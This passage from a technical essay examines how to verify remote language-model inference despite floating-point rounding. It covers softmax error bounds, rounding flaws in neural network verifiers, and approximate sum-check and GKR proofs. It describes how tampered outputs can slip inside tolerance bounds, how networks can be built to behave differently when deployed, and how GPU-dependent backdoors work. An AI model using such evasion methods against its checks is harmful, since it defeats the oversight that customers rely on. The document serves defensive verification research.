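Within the operator, each arithmetic step contributes two errors. It passes on the error in its inputs, multiplied by its own slope, and it adds a fresh rounding error. Softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into weights, shows how this works. It subtracts the largest score from every score, takes exponentials, adds them up, and divides each exponential by the total. Take 1,000 scores between −10 and 10 in FP32, where the unit roundoff *u* is about 6 × 10^-8:

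1. The subtraction can be off by up to 20*u*.
2. The exponential turns this into a relative error of 20*u* and adds 2*u* of its own.
3. The sum passes on these 22*u* and adds up to 999*u* for its 999 additions.
4. The division combines the errors of the exponential and the total, and adds *u*.

Each weight can therefore be off by at most 1,044*u*, or 0.006% of its value, and 999*u* of that comes from the sum. The probabilistic bound replaces the 999*u* with about λ*u*√999 and holds with probability at least 1 − 2*e*^(−λ²/2). With λ = 4, as in TAO, the sum adds 126*u* and the total falls to 171*u*, or 0.001%, with 99.93% confidence.

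That confidence applies to one sum. An operator with a million outputs could have up to about 670 honest values outside the bound on average, and TAO penalises the prover if even one is outside. In practice the risk is small, because measured errors in transformers are 100 to 1,000 times below the bounds. A designer who wanted to rely on the proof alone to protect honest provers could set λ to 7.5. This less than doubles the bound and cuts the average to at most about one such value per million operators of this size.

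The gap exists partly because the bounds scale with the absolute values of the terms. If a sum has 4,096 terms of size 1 with random signs, the total is typically around 64, but the absolute values add up to 4,096. The deterministic bound then allows an error of 1.0, which is 1.6% of the result.

The deterministic bound protects the honest prover more than the customer. A value outside it proves an error, because no correct run on a chip that follows the IEEE floating-point standard could produce that value, whatever the order of the additions. But a tampered value can still fall inside the bound, and some of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded this way, though none succeeded within the measured caps.

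### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Researchers in *neural network verification* prove statements such as "every picture within a given distance of this one gets the same label". The same kind of proof, applied to activations, would show that no deviation within the tolerance can change the token. Size is one obstacle. Leading tools can handle some networks with more than a million neurons, but a model with 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers computes about 150 million hidden-state values for a 1,000-token prompt.

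Rounding is another obstacle, because the proofs usually describe a network that computes with real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a verifier that either proves a network robust around a picture or produces a counterexample. They used classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, with several PyTorch implementations of the same layers. For each implementation, they found pictures that the verifier had declared robust even though the classifier gave a different label to an altered copy within the allowed distance.

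The verifier had accepted any worst-case margin above zero. Jia and Rinard prove that if a continuous network is robust for some inputs of a class but doesn't assign that class to every input, it has inputs with arbitrarily small positive worst-case margins. At such inputs, rounding error can decide the label. The margin rule suggests fixing this by requiring a margin larger than a proven bound on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting a verifier's settings by hand can't replace such a bound.

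An attacker who designs the network can do more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but differently when the hardware adds numbers in a certain order or at a certain precision. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what these networks did once deployed. Computing the proof more precisely wouldn't have helped, since it would still describe the network in exact arithmetic rather than the network as deployed.

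The difference can be as large as the attacker likes because some sums are extremely sensitive to rounding. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 in FP32 and 1 in a 64-bit format. A worst-case rounding bound would reveal this, because it allows an error of up to about 4 on that sum, and no proof that included such an error would succeed. But the bound has to hold for every order of addition, and the interval methods in many verifiers follow only one. Szász and colleagues argue that covering the real deployment is much harder computationally.

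Rounding error changes the layer recursion for a tolerance check only slightly when the weights are ordinary. Each layer adds *t* plus its own rounding error, and since *t* must already exceed the noise in honest runs, the bound roughly doubles at most. If the prover designed the weights, the rounding term can be enormous, and the verifier has to calculate it.

The direct solution is to verify the program as it runs, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verification tools on 912 tasks, from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

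Rounding can invalidate a proof even for simple functions. In exact arithmetic, the activation function *x*/(|*x*| + 1) never decreases as *x* grows, but in FP32 its value is 0.9375 at 15 and 0.93749994 at the third number above 15. Jia and Rinard suggest networks with integer weights and activations as one solution, because integer arithmetic gives the same result in any order.

### Interactive proofs with approximate arithmetic

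An *interactive proof* doesn't need the Lipschitz constant. The verifier asks the prover a series of random questions about the computation, and a false claim almost always leads to an answer that the verifier can recognise as wrong. This takes the verifier far less work than re-running the computation.

Many of these proofs use the *sum-check protocol*, which checks the sum of a polynomial *g* over all 2^*v* ways of setting its *v* variables to 0 or 1. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable that summarises the remaining sum. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then picks a random number *r* and makes the polynomial's value at *r* the new claim. After *v* rounds, the verifier only has to evaluate *g* once. In exact arithmetic, two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at at most *d* points, so a false claim is very unlikely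 to become true during the protocol.

If the verifier allows an error of δ in each round, a false claim no longer has to become true, only to get close enough. A cheating prover can shrink a large initial error a little in every round. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, a paper accepted at the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT 2026, bound the chance that this works. If the prover's claim is wrong by more than Δ, the verifier accepts it with a probability of at most about

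*vd*/|*S*| + 2^*v* × ((*v* + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/*c*)

Here |*S*| is the number of values the verifier draws its random numbers from, and *c* is about 2*d* when those values are complex. The first term comes from the exact protocol, and the tolerance adds the second.

Bitan and colleagues apply this to an inner product with 2^30 (about a billion) terms, for which the proof takes 30 rounds. An inner product is a sum of products, like one entry of a matrix multiplication. For the verifier to catch a false claim half the time, Δ must be 2^111 times as large as δ. With δ = 10^-6, roughly the noise of FP32, the proof would tolerate errors of about 10^27. The prover and verifier therefore need at least 111 extra bits of precision, which would fit in two additional 64-bit words per number. With 227 extra bits, the tolerance adds less than one in a billion to the failure probability. The first term must also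 be small, and in their example it is 1/4 unless the verifier draws from a larger set of numbers.

Removing the interaction between prover and verifier weakens the proof. Designers often replace the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function, so that the prover can publish a single proof for everyone. A cheating prover can then try many messages in private and keep the one that shrinks the error most. With 227 extra bits, the prover still has about a 15% chance of success per attempt, according to the formula that Bitan and colleagues give for a single round. Lowering that chance to 2^-80 would take nearly 4,900 bits.

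Bitan and colleagues left open how to extend the method from one sum to a whole computation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for layered circuits of additions and multiplications. It adapts the GKR protocol, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which starts from a claim about the output, uses sum-check to turn it into a claim about the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. The verifier knows the inputs, so it can check the last claim directly.

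The guarantee has two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claimed output is within Δ₀ of the exact one. If the claimed output is off by more than Δ, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does. The theorem does not cover errors between Δ₀ and Δ.

Das and colleagues work backwards from the inputs to the output, calculating how large an error in each claim must be for the next claim to be detectably wrong. A random challenge can shrink an error by chance, but seldom by much. In a round with a polynomial of degree 2, the chance that the error falls to a millionth of its size is about 0.2%. Allowing for such shrinkage multiplies the required error by a large factor in each round, so the ratio of Δ to Δ₀ grows exponentially with depth, as the Lipschitz bound does.

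The difference is that the prover can offset this ratio with extra bits of precision. A ratio of 2^*b* takes about *b* more bits, so the sufficient precision grows only linearly with depth, up to a logarithmic factor. Tightening Δ by a factor of 1,000 takes about ten more bits.

The number of bits can still be very large. For a circuit with a trillion gates, a depth of 100 and a failure probability of 1%, their analysis allows for up to 12,000 rounds at about 49 bits each, or nearly 600,000 bits per number. A 36-layer transformer is much deeper than 100 levels, since just adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12. Far fewer bits may be enough, because the proof shows only that this many suffice. A protocol designed for matrix multiplication could also use fewer rounds, since an inner product of a billion terms takes only 30.

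Ordinary FP32 results would not be within Δ₀ of the exact output, so the prover would have to run the model a second time at high precision. The verifier could then check that the customer's logits agree with the high-precision ones to within honest noise. Together the two checks would show that the customer's logits are within that noise plus Δ of the exact ones, and the margin rule would identify the safe tokens. Unlike the results of TAO's attack tests, this guarantee would hold against any prover.

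The proof would also catch some backdoors that depend on the type of GPU. An exact replay on that GPU accepts the altered answer, but the proof fails if the answer is far from the result in exact arithmetic. The proof doesn't catch a backdoor that works in exact arithmetic, or a harmful token that was within Δ of being the model's first choice. These proofs only show that an answer is close to the result of the declared computation, so somebody still has to judge whether that computation is safe.

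### Closing the gap between proofs and attacks

For activations, a verifier needs to know the largest shift in the logit gap that a given tolerance allows. Attacks on Qwen3-8B under TAO's caps put this shift at 0.77 logits or more. Lipschitz bounds give an upper limit, but it is too high to be useful. Researchers could narrow the range between these limits by studying the model's behaviour near one honest run instead of across all possible inputs.

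A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the gap with respect to every activation. Applying the sum used earlier for the final hidden state to this gradient gives the largest possible shift if the model responded linearly. This would take about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. For a proof, the researchers would also have to bound the curvature within the tolerance, because the response curves slightly. That should be easier than bounding it everywhere, since the tolerance covers only a tiny region around the run.

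They could do this for 10,000 tokens from ordinary answers, in FP32 and BF16 and at several tolerances, and report the share of tokens whose margin exceeds the proven shift. If the proven shift in FP32 were near 1 logit, about 90% of tokens would be safe, judging by the margins Cooper and colleagues measured. A tighter tolerance would then protect more tokens, and anyone could check this. If the shift were above 20 logits, most tokens would have no guarantee, and the verifier would have to compare final logits or require an exact match.

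Two further results would show whether the other approaches can become practical. One is a model trained with a limit on its sensitivity that matches an ordinary model's accuracy and has a higher ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. The other is a working version of the approximate proof for a single attention layer, and a count of the bits it needs. The proof would be a realistic way to check important answers if it needed a few hundred bits, but not if it needed hundreds of thousands.
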